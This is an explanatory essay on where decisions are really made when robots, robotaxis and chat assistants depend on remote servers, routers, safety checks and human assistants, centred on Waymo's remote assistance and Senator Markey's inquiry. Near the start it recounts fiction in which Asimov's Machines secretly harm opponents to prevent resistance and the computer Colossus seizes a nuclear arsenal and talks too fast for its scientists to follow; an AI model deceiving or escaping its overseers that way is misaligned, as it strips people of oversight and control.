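# Where the decision is made when a machine is the front end of a remote computer

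## How a machine's decisions can be made somewhere else

Many of the machines people meet in public do only part of their own computing. A robot in a hotel lobby, a driverless taxi, a voice assistant on a phone and a chat window in a browser all exchange data with computers in other buildings, and sometimes with staff who work at those computers. The part the public meets is the front end, and the remote computers and any staff are the centre. A connection between the two carries requests one way and answers or instructions the other. It often also carries telemetry, which is data a machine sends about its own state and surroundings. Engineers call this arrangement "cloud robotics" when the front end is a robot. The survey *Edge Computing and its Application in Robotics* (2025) traces the term to the roboticist James Kuffner in 2010.

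Saying that a machine decides means only that some component picked one action when others were possible. The rule the component uses to pick is its policy, which may be a written instruction or what a neural network has learned from examples. The component can be in the machine or a thousand kilometres away, and the people who shaped its policy may work in yet another place.

Fiction writers imagined this long before anyone connected a robot to a data centre. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four regional Machines run the world economy. Their apparent errors are small, deliberate harms to their opponents, which the Machines keep secret so that nobody will resist. Asimov's Multivac, in stories from 1955 onwards, is a government computer, usually deep underground, that people consult through terminals. In "Franchise", it questions one representative citizen and uses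 the answers to fill every elected office. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer inside the Rocky Mountains is given control of a nuclear arsenal. It announces its rule openly, but its exchange with a Soviet counterpart runs too fast for the scientists to follow.

An invented, more ordinary case is more useful for comparing real designs. A guest reaches a hotel at 10:40 after a night flight and asks the reception robot for her room. She sees only the robot, which replies that check-in opens at 15:00. Software on the robot turned her speech into text, which went to a large language model that another company runs in a data centre. The model also received her booking and a page of instructions from the hotel manager, including a rule against early check-in for anyone who has not paid for it. Software on the robot then turned the model's reply into sound. A supervisor in an office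 in another city watches eight lobbies on a screen and can type over any reply.

### Ways of dividing the work

In the simplest arrangement, the remote computer makes every decision. The front end is a bare terminal that passes on what it receives and carries out the instructions that come back, as the hotel robot would if it were only a microphone and a loudspeaker. This arrangement is rare in machines that move. *Cloud-Assisted Remote Control for Aerial Robots* (2025) describes a system that comes close. A simulated flying robot runs in one software container and the programs that steer it run in another, with an emulated network between them, but the robot keeps its own low-level controller.

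Speed is the main reason some decisions have to be made on the robot itself. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates at which current humanoid robots run their layers of software. GR00T N1 interprets images and language 10 times a second and issues movements 120 times a second; Helix runs its vision-to-movement policy 200 times a second and its joint control around a thousand times a second. A joint controller therefore has about one millisecond for each cycle, and a round trip to a distant server commonly takes many times that. A wheeled robot that loses its connection can stop, but a walking one has to keep balancing, and a late command can make it fall. Planning, learning and software updates can all wait for a server. The survey concludes that one should ask how far each function depends on the network, rather than how far the robot as a whole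 does.

A common compromise is for the centre to pick the goal and the robot to pick the movements. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (Liu, Ohsita and colleagues, 2026) describes one such split. A cloud model takes the robot's camera images and the user's words and returns a coarse target. The on-board controller works out a path and keeps the robot clear of obstacles. The robot needs its next target before it has finished with the current one, so the software adds up the time to send a request, the predicted time for the model to run, the time to fetch the reply and a margin for error. It uses this total to steer the robot towards a spot with good reception before sending the request. The need to consult the centre therefore affects the route, even though the on-board controller picks every step. The team tested the method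 only in simulation, on flat-floor navigation with an emulated cloud model.

The division of work between a robot and a remote computer can vary. *Supercomputing for High-speed Avoidance and Reactive Planning in Robots* (2025) describes FogROS2, a framework that lets developers choose which of a robot's programs run on board and which run in the cloud. Two robots with identical bodies may therefore plan their movements in different places. The usual rule of thumb, according to the survey *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), is to handle simple and urgent tasks locally and send complex ones to a remote computer.

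Some machines act alone and seek advice only when their confidence is low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a software agent that works this way. A small model picks a tool in about 30 milliseconds and gives the choice a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, 0.65 in the guide's sample code, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it consults a large language model, which takes about half a second. Over a task of 20 steps, consulting the large model every time would take 10 seconds and never consulting it would take 0.6, so designers have a reason to keep consultation rare. Robotaxis that use remote assistance follow the same pattern, except that a person sends the advice or confirmation, while the vehicle's own software still steers and brakes. The hotel robot might answer a question about the lift by itself and send out only the request for an early room.

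Remote driving goes further, since a person elsewhere directly steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle. In the lobby, the equivalent would be a supervisor typing every sentence the robot speaks. A guest could hardly tell the supervisor from the hosted model, although the robot's pauses might differ.

A machine can also carry its whole policy on board and act without a connection, yet still follow choices that someone made at the centre. The developer trains the policy, copies it to every machine and replaces it from time to time. A hotel robot of this type would keep refusing early guests under last week's rule even if it were disconnected. Nguyen and colleagues include a nightly skill update in their factory example, and they list the spread of unsafe knowledge through a whole fleet as a risk of networking.

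With a chat window, most of the work happens at the far end, and there may be a further choice there before any model reads the question. A router is software that decides which of several models will answer a request. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, define it as a function *r*: *Q* → *R* that assigns each query in a set *Q* to one model in a roster *R*. Many routers, they write, score each model on each query as

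predicted accuracy − λ × predicted cost

and send the query to the model with the highest score. The penalty λ never appears in the chat window. Whoever sets it has settled, for every later user, how much better an expensive model must promise to be before the router will pay for it.

Wang and colleagues put 800 test questions to six commercial routers in 14 settings and found at most a weak tendency to send harder questions to stronger models. On a scale where +1 means that harder questions always go to more capable models and 0 means no relation, no router scored above +0.20. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from any one benchmark to the same model, whatever their difficulty. The team works at a company, Fastino Labs, and entered its own router, which tracked difficulty better but gave no more accurate answers than a random choice between two good models at the same cost. The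 benchmarks differ from ordinary hotel or office traffic, so the figures may not carry over, but they do make it unwise to guess from a question which model answered it.

Microsoft sells a router that is itself a trained language model, and the firm that deploys it chooses its mode. The default mode picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within a small band of the best, for example 1 to 2 per cent. A cost mode widens the band to 5 or 6 per cent, and a quality mode ignores price. Unless the firm lists the models it permits, Microsoft changes the pool of models itself. According to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026), one such change in the summer of 2026 added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and removed four older models, and teams on the default setting received it without redeploying anything. The catalogue page for Microsoft's *model-router*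 has since listed GPT-6.1 models under a version label that still reads 2025-11-18. A hotel on the default setting could thus have a different model behind its robot from one day to the next, while the name in its own configuration stayed the same.

This design reached a large public in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took it for a single model, when a router was choosing among several, some weaker and cheaper than others. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that OpenAI's presentation of GPT-5 blurred the meaning of "model", because the routing and the safety mechanisms are now taken for part of the model. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that conversations on sensitive or emotional topics might move to a different model partway through, and that the system chose the model separately for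 each message.

A front end can also pass requests to another front end. Since 9 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT's voice mode can call on GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra when a question needs a search or harder reasoning. Apple's Siri hands some requests to ChatGPT. With iOS 26, 9to5Mac notes, those requests switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, though users were still talking to Siri.

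The longest path runs through an orchestrator, a program or model that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes one inside a customer assistant that handles reservations and listings. A planner model chooses what to do. Selector tools work out which reservation the customer means, or return nothing, and another tool limits the planner to the actions the assistant can show this customer at this point in the conversation. A separate, smaller model then writes the reply, so the words on the screen come from a component that did not choose the action. In the hotel, a housekeeping agent might check whether a room is clean, a second agent might check whether the booking includes early arrival, and a third might phrase the answer. A delegation chain is the sequence of people, models and agents that an instruction passes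 through before something happens. If the housekeeping agent wrongly reports that no room is clean, the refusal originates with that agent, two steps before the sentence the guest hears.

### Three kinds of control

People who argue about who controls such a machine are often talking about different powers. Momentary choice is the power to pick the current action. Policy-setting is the power to determine in advance how the machine will act, through training, updates or instructions. Override is the power to stop, veto or replace an action, and a person can hold it for years without using it. In the hotel, these powers are held in at least three places at once.

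| Who or what | Where | Momentary choice | Policy-setting | Override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech software | On the robot | Which words reach the model | None | None |
| Hosted model | Data centre | Refuse or grant the room | None | None |
| Model's developer | Its own offices | None | Training and updates | Automatic checks that block a reply |
| Hotel manager | The hotel | None | Written instructions | Can switch the robot off |
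| Supervisor | Another city | None until she steps in | None | Can replace the reply |

The cells are less distinct in practice. When the supervisor types over a reply, she makes the momentary choice for that sentence only. Setting the confidence threshold in an advice-seeking machine or the λ in a router is policy-setting, but it determines which component makes each momentary choice. An engineer who raises the threshold from 0.65 to 0.9 sends many more guests' requests to the larger model without making a decision about any particular guest.

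Policy-setting can also change a machine's behaviour without changing its name. In February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, in ChatGPT and in the version that other firms build on, to give replies that were "more measured and grounded in tone" (OpenAI, 2026). If a hotel's robot receptionist ran on that model, its replies would have been slightly different the next morning without anyone at the hotel touching it.

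Overriding a machine's decision does not require a human. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that automatic checks run on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. If a check flags a request, the system may block it or run it again on a less capable model. Users can turn off the automatic switching, in which case a flagged conversation pauses instead, but the checks still run.

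When a person holds the override, its value depends on how much time she has and what happens if she does nothing. The hotel supervisor watches eight lobbies and has perhaps two seconds before the robot speaks, so most refusals will reach the guest before she has read them. In the factory Nguyen and colleagues describe, a supervisor approves exceptions. Both firms could truthfully advertise human oversight, but if a factory robot has to wait for approval, it won't act until the supervisor gives it, whereas the hotel robot will act unless its supervisor intervenes.

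### Which component made the difference

Under a counterfactual test, a component matters to a decision if changing only that component would have changed the action. If the manager's line had said that check-in opens at ten, the robot would have given the guest her room, so the instruction mattered. If the speech software had been another brand that produced the same text, she would still have had to wait until three, so the software did not matter that morning. It would have mattered if she had said that she had paid for early arrival and the software had dropped those words.

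The hosted model computed the refusal, but most capable models would probably have refused too, given the same booking and the same clear instruction, so swapping one for another would probably not change the outcome. With a vaguer instruction, such as "use your judgement about early arrivals", the same swap might well change the answer. The component that runs a computation and the component that determines its outcome can be different, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second.

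The test has limits even in this small example. Its result depends on what replaces the component, since using a different model is not the same change as removing the model. It also counts omissions as causes. A supervisor could have changed the outcome by typing "yes", so her doing nothing passes the test. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the door locks also reject all new keys before 15:00. The guest would still have no room if only the manager's line or only the locks were changed, so the test would wrongly imply that neither was a cause. Formal definitions of causation add conditions to handle such cases.

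Nguyen and colleagues use a related method, which they call a removal test, to tell whether two robots are truly collaborating or merely coordinating. They take one robot away and see whether the other can still complete its own part. This tests ability, so the result can mislead anyone asking where decisions are made. The hotel robot would still work without its supervisor, but it would sometimes turn away a guest she would have let in.

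### Why outsiders cannot see it

A guest could not apply the counterfactual test, because she cannot see or change the components. When the link between the robot and its server is encrypted, someone on the hotel's network can see that the two are exchanging data, but not what the data contain. A shared interface can also hide which model is answering. In Microsoft's description of its router, an application sends its request to one address and gets its answer back in the same way whichever model produced it, and the application's code does not change. The hotel's programmer can still find out which model answered, because, as Microsoft points out to developers, a field in the returned data names it.

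Commercial secrecy adds to the opacity. A firm may treat its suppliers, written instructions and routing rules as trade secrets. Wang and colleagues tested six commercial routers but left open whether they use the λ formula. Firms can lift this secrecy whenever they like. Anthropic, for example, puts a notice in the conversation when its system switches models, and labels the reply with the name of the model that produced it.

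The remaining cause is that the law often doesn't require disclosure. *The Pursuit of Reasons in the Age of Algorithmic Authority*, an opinion piece in Open Forum, gives the example of a worker whose employer dismisses him because an algorithm scored him as unreliable. He may have no right to see how the algorithm reached the score, and he may not even learn that there was one. The piece doesn't survey any particular country's law, and disclosure duties vary from place to place.

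Finding the computer that makes a decision is a separate task from explaining the computation inside it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it works. Full disclosure would not remove the third kind. An engineer with the hotel's complete logs could identify the model that received the guest's request, the server it ran on and the instructions it was given, and still be unable to explain why the network produced a refusal. Conversely, a researcher could thoroughly understand the model's inner workings without knowing whether the desk was using that model at 10:40.

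## The view that the visible machine decides and the centre only advises

Companies that run driverless taxis say that the car drives itself and that remote staff only give it advice. Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer of Waymo, made this case to the Senate commerce committee on 4 February 2026. Waymo has more than 3,000 driverless cars in six American cities, and Senator Edward Markey was questioning him about the staff who help them when they get stuck. Peña disclosed that some of these staff work in the Philippines. "They provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles," he said, according to SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). In the longer quotation in Futurism's *Splitting Hairs*, he called the assistant's reply "just one additional input" to the car and said the car is always in charge of driving.

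Some reporters took this as an admission of wrongdoing. Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* first described the cars as "switching control" to remote drivers, and the technology site TechSpot later corrected the article. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* counters the alarm by pointing out that Waymo had explained the arrangement on its website in May 2024.

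Ryan McNamara (2026), Waymo's head of operations, described the assistants' work in a letter to Markey dated 17 February. About 70 are on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. They do not watch the cars, and hear from one only when its software sends a question. The assistant replies with information or advice, which the software can use or reject, and then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. McNamara, a former naval pilot, objected to comparisons with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while an assistant usually deals with a car for only a few seconds.

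The staffing figures support him. Seventy people on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the cars give more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants never paused, they would have less than two minutes for each ride, so they cannot be steering the cars for most of the journey.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes the same claim as Waymo. Its general counsel, Christopher Nalevanko, told Markey that remote staff might assess a scene or suggest a path, and that the driving software then determines whether and how to act on the suggestion. He also wrote that the remote team monitors the fleet but joins in only when the software asks. In an interview for Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Susanna Gallun, a transport policy researcher at the University of Texas, treats remote assistance, remote monitoring and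 remote driving as separate jobs. *Lessons in Remote Supervision & AV Operations* (Riggs, 2024) calls for monitoring systems that give continuous feedback to both the vehicle's control systems and its remote operators. Monitoring makes Zoox's claim less clear-cut than Waymo's, because someone who watches continuously could notice a problem before the car's software does and might then act without being asked.

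### The driving task in the engineering standard

Peña's phrase "dynamic driving task" comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard maintained by the engineering body SAE International. The standard sorts vehicles into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), by how much of this task the vehicle's system performs. The task covers everything a driver has to do in real time: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears on it, and planning manoeuvres such as a lane change. It excludes choosing the destination and the points to pass on the way. A passenger who tells a taxi driver where to go therefore performs no part of the driving task, and neither does the dispatcher who sends the taxi.

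The standard defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The person may classify an object, set a new goal or supply a path, but the system performs the driving task throughout. BSI (2023), the British standards body, adapted the definition and added that assistance excludes immediate safety-critical intervention. A remote driver, by contrast, performs the driving task in real time and, in BSI's definition, has the authority to overrule the automated system.

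In an example from SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car's lane, and the car can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The car signals a person in the operations centre. If she watches through its cameras and uses a joystick linked to its steering and brakes, she is driving remotely. If she sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, she is assisting. The version of this interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) puts the remotely driven car at Level 3, where the system still relies on a human to take over, and the assisted car at Level 4, where it does not.

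On this account advice cannot transfer the driving task, because the task consists of the real-time work and the adviser does none of it. The argument follows from the definition, but the definition classifies jobs and does not measure influence. In both versions of the example, the person in the operations centre may be the one who judges that crossing the line is acceptable. An assistant who supplies a path also comes close to planning a manoeuvre, which the standard counts as part of driving. The companies reply that the software has to check the path before following it. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) relies on an industry guide to remote assistance under which only the automated system decides how to execute a suggestion safely. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025, partly to check whether the assistants' work met the definition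 of assistance rather than driving, and McNamara reports that the firm confirmed that Waymo adhered to that guide.

Two critics want more than the definition provides. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says a car qualifies as Level 4 if, while it waits for an answer, it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. He doubts that stopping in a live traffic lane, as Waymo's cars did during a San Francisco blackout, should count as a minimal risk condition. Philip Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, thinks the labels distract from whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

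### One request for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and McNamara's letter together describe a request from start to finish. Suppose a car approaches roadworks with cones in an unusual pattern, and its software cannot determine with confidence which lane they close. The software sends a question to the centre. It may do so even when it could proceed with confidence, because a second opinion is easy to get.

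A server at the centre then matches the question with an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened earlier. For the cones, she only has to indicate which lane is closed. In other cases she might ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex ones, draw a suggested path. In one of Waymo's examples, a truck needs to get through a narrow, blocked street, and the assistant makes room by guiding the car into a private driveway, which it would not normally enter.

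The car's software keeps working on the problem while it waits for the assistant's answer. McNamara writes that the average time between question and answer is "a matter of seconds", and in the vast majority of cases the software resolves its own uncertainty before the answer arrives. By the counterfactual test, the assistant made no difference to those decisions, because the car would have done the same without her.

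If the answer arrives in time, the software compares it with what the sensors now detect. It can follow the advice, delay or refuse. McNamara points to a video in which an assistant suggests a route and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter its path. Once the road is clear, the car backs up to make space, the assistant proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. When the software finds no safe way to proceed, it stops the car. The car may later set off again by itself, or Waymo may have to send a roadside crew to retrieve it.

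A Motional car first stops safely, then sends a remote assistant a question and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another. May Mobility's assistants can approve choices that take a car outside its pre-approved behaviour. The software in both companies' cars can still reject unsafe advice, so an assistant cannot force a manoeuvre on the car. But if the car would have stayed where it was without her approval, her decision determined whether it moved, even though the software did all the steering.

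For this view to hold, the car must also refuse unsafe advice in practice. All seven companies that answered Markey gave some assurance that their software would not carry out unsafe advice, but a Waymo car has passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. None of the seven disclosed how often assistance changes a car's plan.

### The argument from delay

The best evidence that the car must do the driving is the time a message takes to reach the centre and return. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. To react to something on the road, an assistant would need the camera images to reach her, time to respond, and time for her response to reach the car. The distance the car covers meanwhile is

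distance = speed × (delay out + human response time + delay back)

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. The table applies the formula to the figures in the companies' letters and in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the inquiry. It assumes equal delays in both directions except for Motional, which gave a figure for each direction. The last column allows the assistant one second to respond.

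| Company | Typical one-way delay | Distance in a round trip | Distance with one second added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 4 m | 18 m |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | 7 m | 21 m |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 3–4 m | 17–18 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 6 m | 19 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back | 5 m | 19 m |
| Zoox | Worst case only, 333 ms | – | – |
| Aurora | None given | – | – |
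| Tesla | None given | – | – |

A car that brakes hard on a dry road can stop from 50 km/h in about 12 metres. If a child ran out 15 metres ahead, software on board could stop the car in time, but an assistant's order to brake would arrive too late to stop the car before it reached her. One second is also a low estimate for the delay. If the whole exchange took three seconds, the car would cover 42 metres before the order arrived.

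Typical figures understate the problem, because some messages take much longer. McNamara gave a median delay for Waymo but no worst case, although Markey had asked for one. May Mobility's worst case is 500 milliseconds, several times its usual delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that nobody has established a dangerous level for remote assistance. Asked about delay, Aurora said its trucks are safe without a reply, because a truck should pull off the road by itself if no specialist responds.

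Markey and Waymo disagree about whether it matters that some assistants are overseas. McNamara argues that the network route affects delay more than physical distance does, since Waymo's two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. Markey's staff reply that the overseas delay is still two-thirds higher. Both are right, but a car at 50 km/h travels only about 3 metres further during the longer round trip of the signal, and it travels much further while the assistant thinks. Delay is a strong reason not to let anyone drive a fast-moving car remotely, but it gives little reason to prefer an assistant in Michigan to one in the Philippines.

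The calculation proves that split-second control has to be on board, but it doesn't apply to choices that can wait, which make up most of an assistant's work. Motional's cars are usually stationary or moving very slowly during a request, so an assistant has time to judge whether a lane is closed, whether to enter a driveway, or whether to go round an obstruction instead of waiting behind it. Some of those choices carry more risk than the small steering corrections the software makes every second.

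Delay need not rule out remote driving at low speed either, and even a company whose software makes nearly all the decisions may keep a way for a person to move the car. Tesla allows its remote staff to take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool with which a specially trained assistant in the United States could prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, although McNamara says nobody has used it outside training.

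### Robots that carry their models with them

Makers of humanoid robots can make a similar case, and delay matters even more for them. The humanoid control model Helix would run its movement policy 60 times during a 300-millisecond round trip to a remote computer. Figure, which developed Helix, announced in February 2025 that the whole model runs on low-power graphics processors inside the robot, including the larger network that interprets camera images and spoken instructions and the smaller one that produces movements. Google DeepMind followed in June 2025 with Gemini Robotics On-Device, which it said runs on the robot and needs no data network. If these descriptions are accurate, such a robot can pick up a cup without using a remote computer.

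Much still comes from the centre. Figure trained the first version of Helix on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating robots remotely, so their choices shaped the movements the robot now produces by itself. A robot with its whole policy on board may also need a person's help when it meets something new. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman expects any really useful machine of this kind to need such help.

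Driverless cars depend on their makers in the same way. Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026) states that Waymo issues no software update until it has passed a review that ends with a board of three executives: the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a recall over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes and junctions where police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo addressed it with a software update. Each car still made its own momentary choices at those junctions, but Waymo had changed the policy behind them for the whole fleet.

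## The view that the centre decides and the machine carries it out

Critics of the driverless-taxi companies mostly accept that the car steers itself, but they argue that steering is the wrong measure of who decides. On an ordinary trip, a robotaxi makes thousands of small corrections that almost any competent driver would also make. Occasionally it meets something its software cannot interpret, and what it does next may determine whether it injures somebody. If a person at the centre settles those few cases, the centre makes the momentary choices that matter most. The centre also sets the policy for all the others and can stop the whole fleet.

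### The rare cases that reach the centre

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, makes the argument most fully in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025). He reckons that engineers could automate 98 per cent of driving 30 years ago and have struggled with the last 2 per cent ever since. The rest is edge cases, which are rare situations unlike the examples the software learned from. Cars from two robotaxi companies have driven into freshly poured concrete because the markings around it did not look enough like the roadworks in their training data. Koopman doesn't think needing human help with such cases is a failure of the technology.

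Some questions that may reach a remote assistant are hard to describe as requests for a hint. Koopman's list in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* includes reading the hand signals of someone directing traffic, judging whether a shape in the road is a person, and deciding whether a car may move after a crash that could have involved a pedestrian. In January 2024 an assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, and a moped rider who had the green light fell, presumably while reacting to the car. Nobody reported an injury.

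Koopman himself describes a gap in this argument, which is that a car has to detect a problem before it can request help. He thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect one. The centre settles only the cases that the car refers to it, and in San Francisco a car belonging to the company Cruise did not wait for its centre to answer. It hit a woman and sent an alert, then began to pull over and dragged her along underneath.

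### A school bus in Austin

The best-documented example of a wrong answer from the centre occurred in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles drove past the bus in the lane alongside. The Waymo car sent the centre the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind did the same, and there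 was no crash.

The car had stopped correctly and sent the assistant the right question. If the assistant had answered "Yes", the car would very probably have stayed where it was, so by the counterfactual test the answer mattered. Markey's office cites the case to dispute the companies' assurance that their software would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox, for instance, had written that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality".

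How much the software contributed is less clear. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or published how the software weighed the assistant's answer against the car's own sensor data. Austin's school district had been reporting similar incidents since the start of the school year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened an evaluation in October 2025 after a news report of a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta, and on 10 December Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software in 3,067 cars. The NTSB has also begun looking into another Austin case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), but it mentions an assistant's answer only in the case of 12 January. If some of the other cars passed buses without any advice, the "No" may have confirmed an error the software was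 already prone to make.

Markey's office also asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw out-of-date information. Neither seems likely. The only Waymo assistants who don't need an American licence work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so even images a fraction of a second old would have shown them.

The car in Austin could send the centre a question because it was standing still. Another Waymo car, which hit a student in Santa Monica, had been travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked to a stop without waiting for anyone. An assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The centre has the most influence over hard cases in which the car can wait, but some of the worst cases on a road leave no time to wait.

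### From an accelerator pedal to a piece of advice

The companies can still say that the assistant in Austin only gave advice. Koopman attacks that distinction with a thought experiment about a shuttle that follows a guide wire along a public road, so its operator only has to stop and start it at traffic lights. He then changes the arrangement a little at a time.

1. The operator sits in the shuttle with an accelerator and a brake. If he accelerates at a red light and hits someone, he is plainly the driver.
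2. He moves to a remote centre, where he has a video feed and the same controls.
3. A touch screen with "stop" and "go" buttons replaces the pedals.
4. Software takes over at the lights, while he watches and corrects its mistakes.
5. When the software is unsure of a colour, it stops the shuttle and asks him whether the light is green or red.
6. The software becomes so reliable that he works in a call centre and connects to a shuttle only when the question appears. His "go" now passes through a neural network, which almost always responds by moving the shuttle.
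7. The company renames him a remote assistant and announces that he gives advice.

Nothing technical changes at the last step, and Koopman can find no earlier step at which the operator obviously stops being a driver. He concludes that such an assistant is in effect a backup driver whom the software calls when it is stuck. He also answers Peña's phrase "one additional input" by pointing out that an accelerator pedal has for decades been one input among many to the computer that sets the power at the wheels. He suggests that a Waymo car might be said to drop to Level 2, where a human has to supervise the software, for the few tens of seconds that a request lasts, and then return to Level 4.

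A chain of small steps can show that a line is hard to draw without showing that the cases at either end are alike. Koopman's argument depends most on step six, which assumes that the shuttle will move when the operator presses "go". But Waymo wrote in 2024, in a passage that NDTV reproduces, that its software "does not rely solely on the inputs it receives" from an assistant. Koopman counts someone as a remote driver if their advice has "a high probability of changing vehicle behavior" in a way that affects safety. Whether Waymo's assistants are drivers in his sense therefore depends on how often the cars do what the assistants tell them, and Waymo has not published that figure.

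A reader of Koopman's earlier article objected that a car could rely on what a remote assistant said about the way ahead and still brake for anything in front of it. That would protect a pedestrian who was already in the road, if the sensors worked. Such braking would have helped little in Austin, where the car had to wait in case a child stepped out.

The comparison with a backup driver also overstates what a Waymo assistant can do. Unlike a backup driver, she cannot brake. Koopman estimates that someone who has to take over in a chaotic scene may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, whereas Waymo's assistants usually answer within seconds. A few seconds may be enough to recognise the colour of a light, but it is not long to work out what has happened after a crash.

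### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, the day before the Senate hearing, Markey sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The questions covered how often assistants intervene, their location and qualifications, connection delays and cybersecurity. His staff later sent more questions. Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene.

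The companies were more open about staffing. Waymo, the only one with assistants overseas, requires them to hold a driving licence from the country where they work, but not an American one. Motional's assistants all have American licences, except for a few who cannot get one because of a physical disability. The office regards an American licence as a basic requirement because the rules of the road vary from place to place. According to NDTV, Waymo responds that it trains its overseas staff in local American traffic rules and requires background checks and drug screening. Koopman expects the pressure to cut costs to eventually lead some company to give the assistant's job to a chatbot, and the centre would then decide the hard cases without a person.

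Tesla's silence about how often its staff intervene is the hardest to defend, because they can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The missing figure would therefore include some interventions that anyone would call remote driving.

The office treats the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the cars are. Several companies also said that a car will pull over and stop if it cannot reach an assistant in time, and the office replies that such a car relies on the assistant. But the companies' assurances were about safety, and a car that can stop safely without help needs the assistant only to finish its journey, not to avoid a crash.

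A request for advice does not prove that the car depends on it either. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 questions in a day. In 900 cases the software settles the matter before the reply arrives, and in another 90 the human assistant confirms what the car would have done anyway, so the answers change what a car does only ten times. A critic could truthfully cite 1,000 requests for human help, while the company could truthfully cite ten changed decisions. One of those ten might still be serious, for example if it involved a school bus.

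The figures Waymo has released are consistent with almost any level of influence by its assistants. Seventy people working without a break could answer more than four million ten-second requests a week, or about ten for each ride. The true number could be one request in every hundred rides or several in each. Until Waymo publishes that number and the share of answers that change what a car does, neither critics nor Waymo can show whether the centre contributes a great deal or little. Publishing only the number of requests would carry a risk. Koopman warns that pressure to reduce such a number makes cars less safe, because a car that sends fewer requests will sometimes go ahead when it should have waited.

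### Staff behind the shop and the household robot

Amazon has had a similar argument over its Just Walk Out shops, where cameras and sensors record what customers take and the receipt arrives by email after they leave. The news site The Information reported that more than 1,000 remote employees labelled video to train the system and reviewed cases where it failed. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that in mid-2022 the system needed about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50. The reviewers were in India, according to Ohio State University's *How does Just Walk Out know what I’m buying?*.

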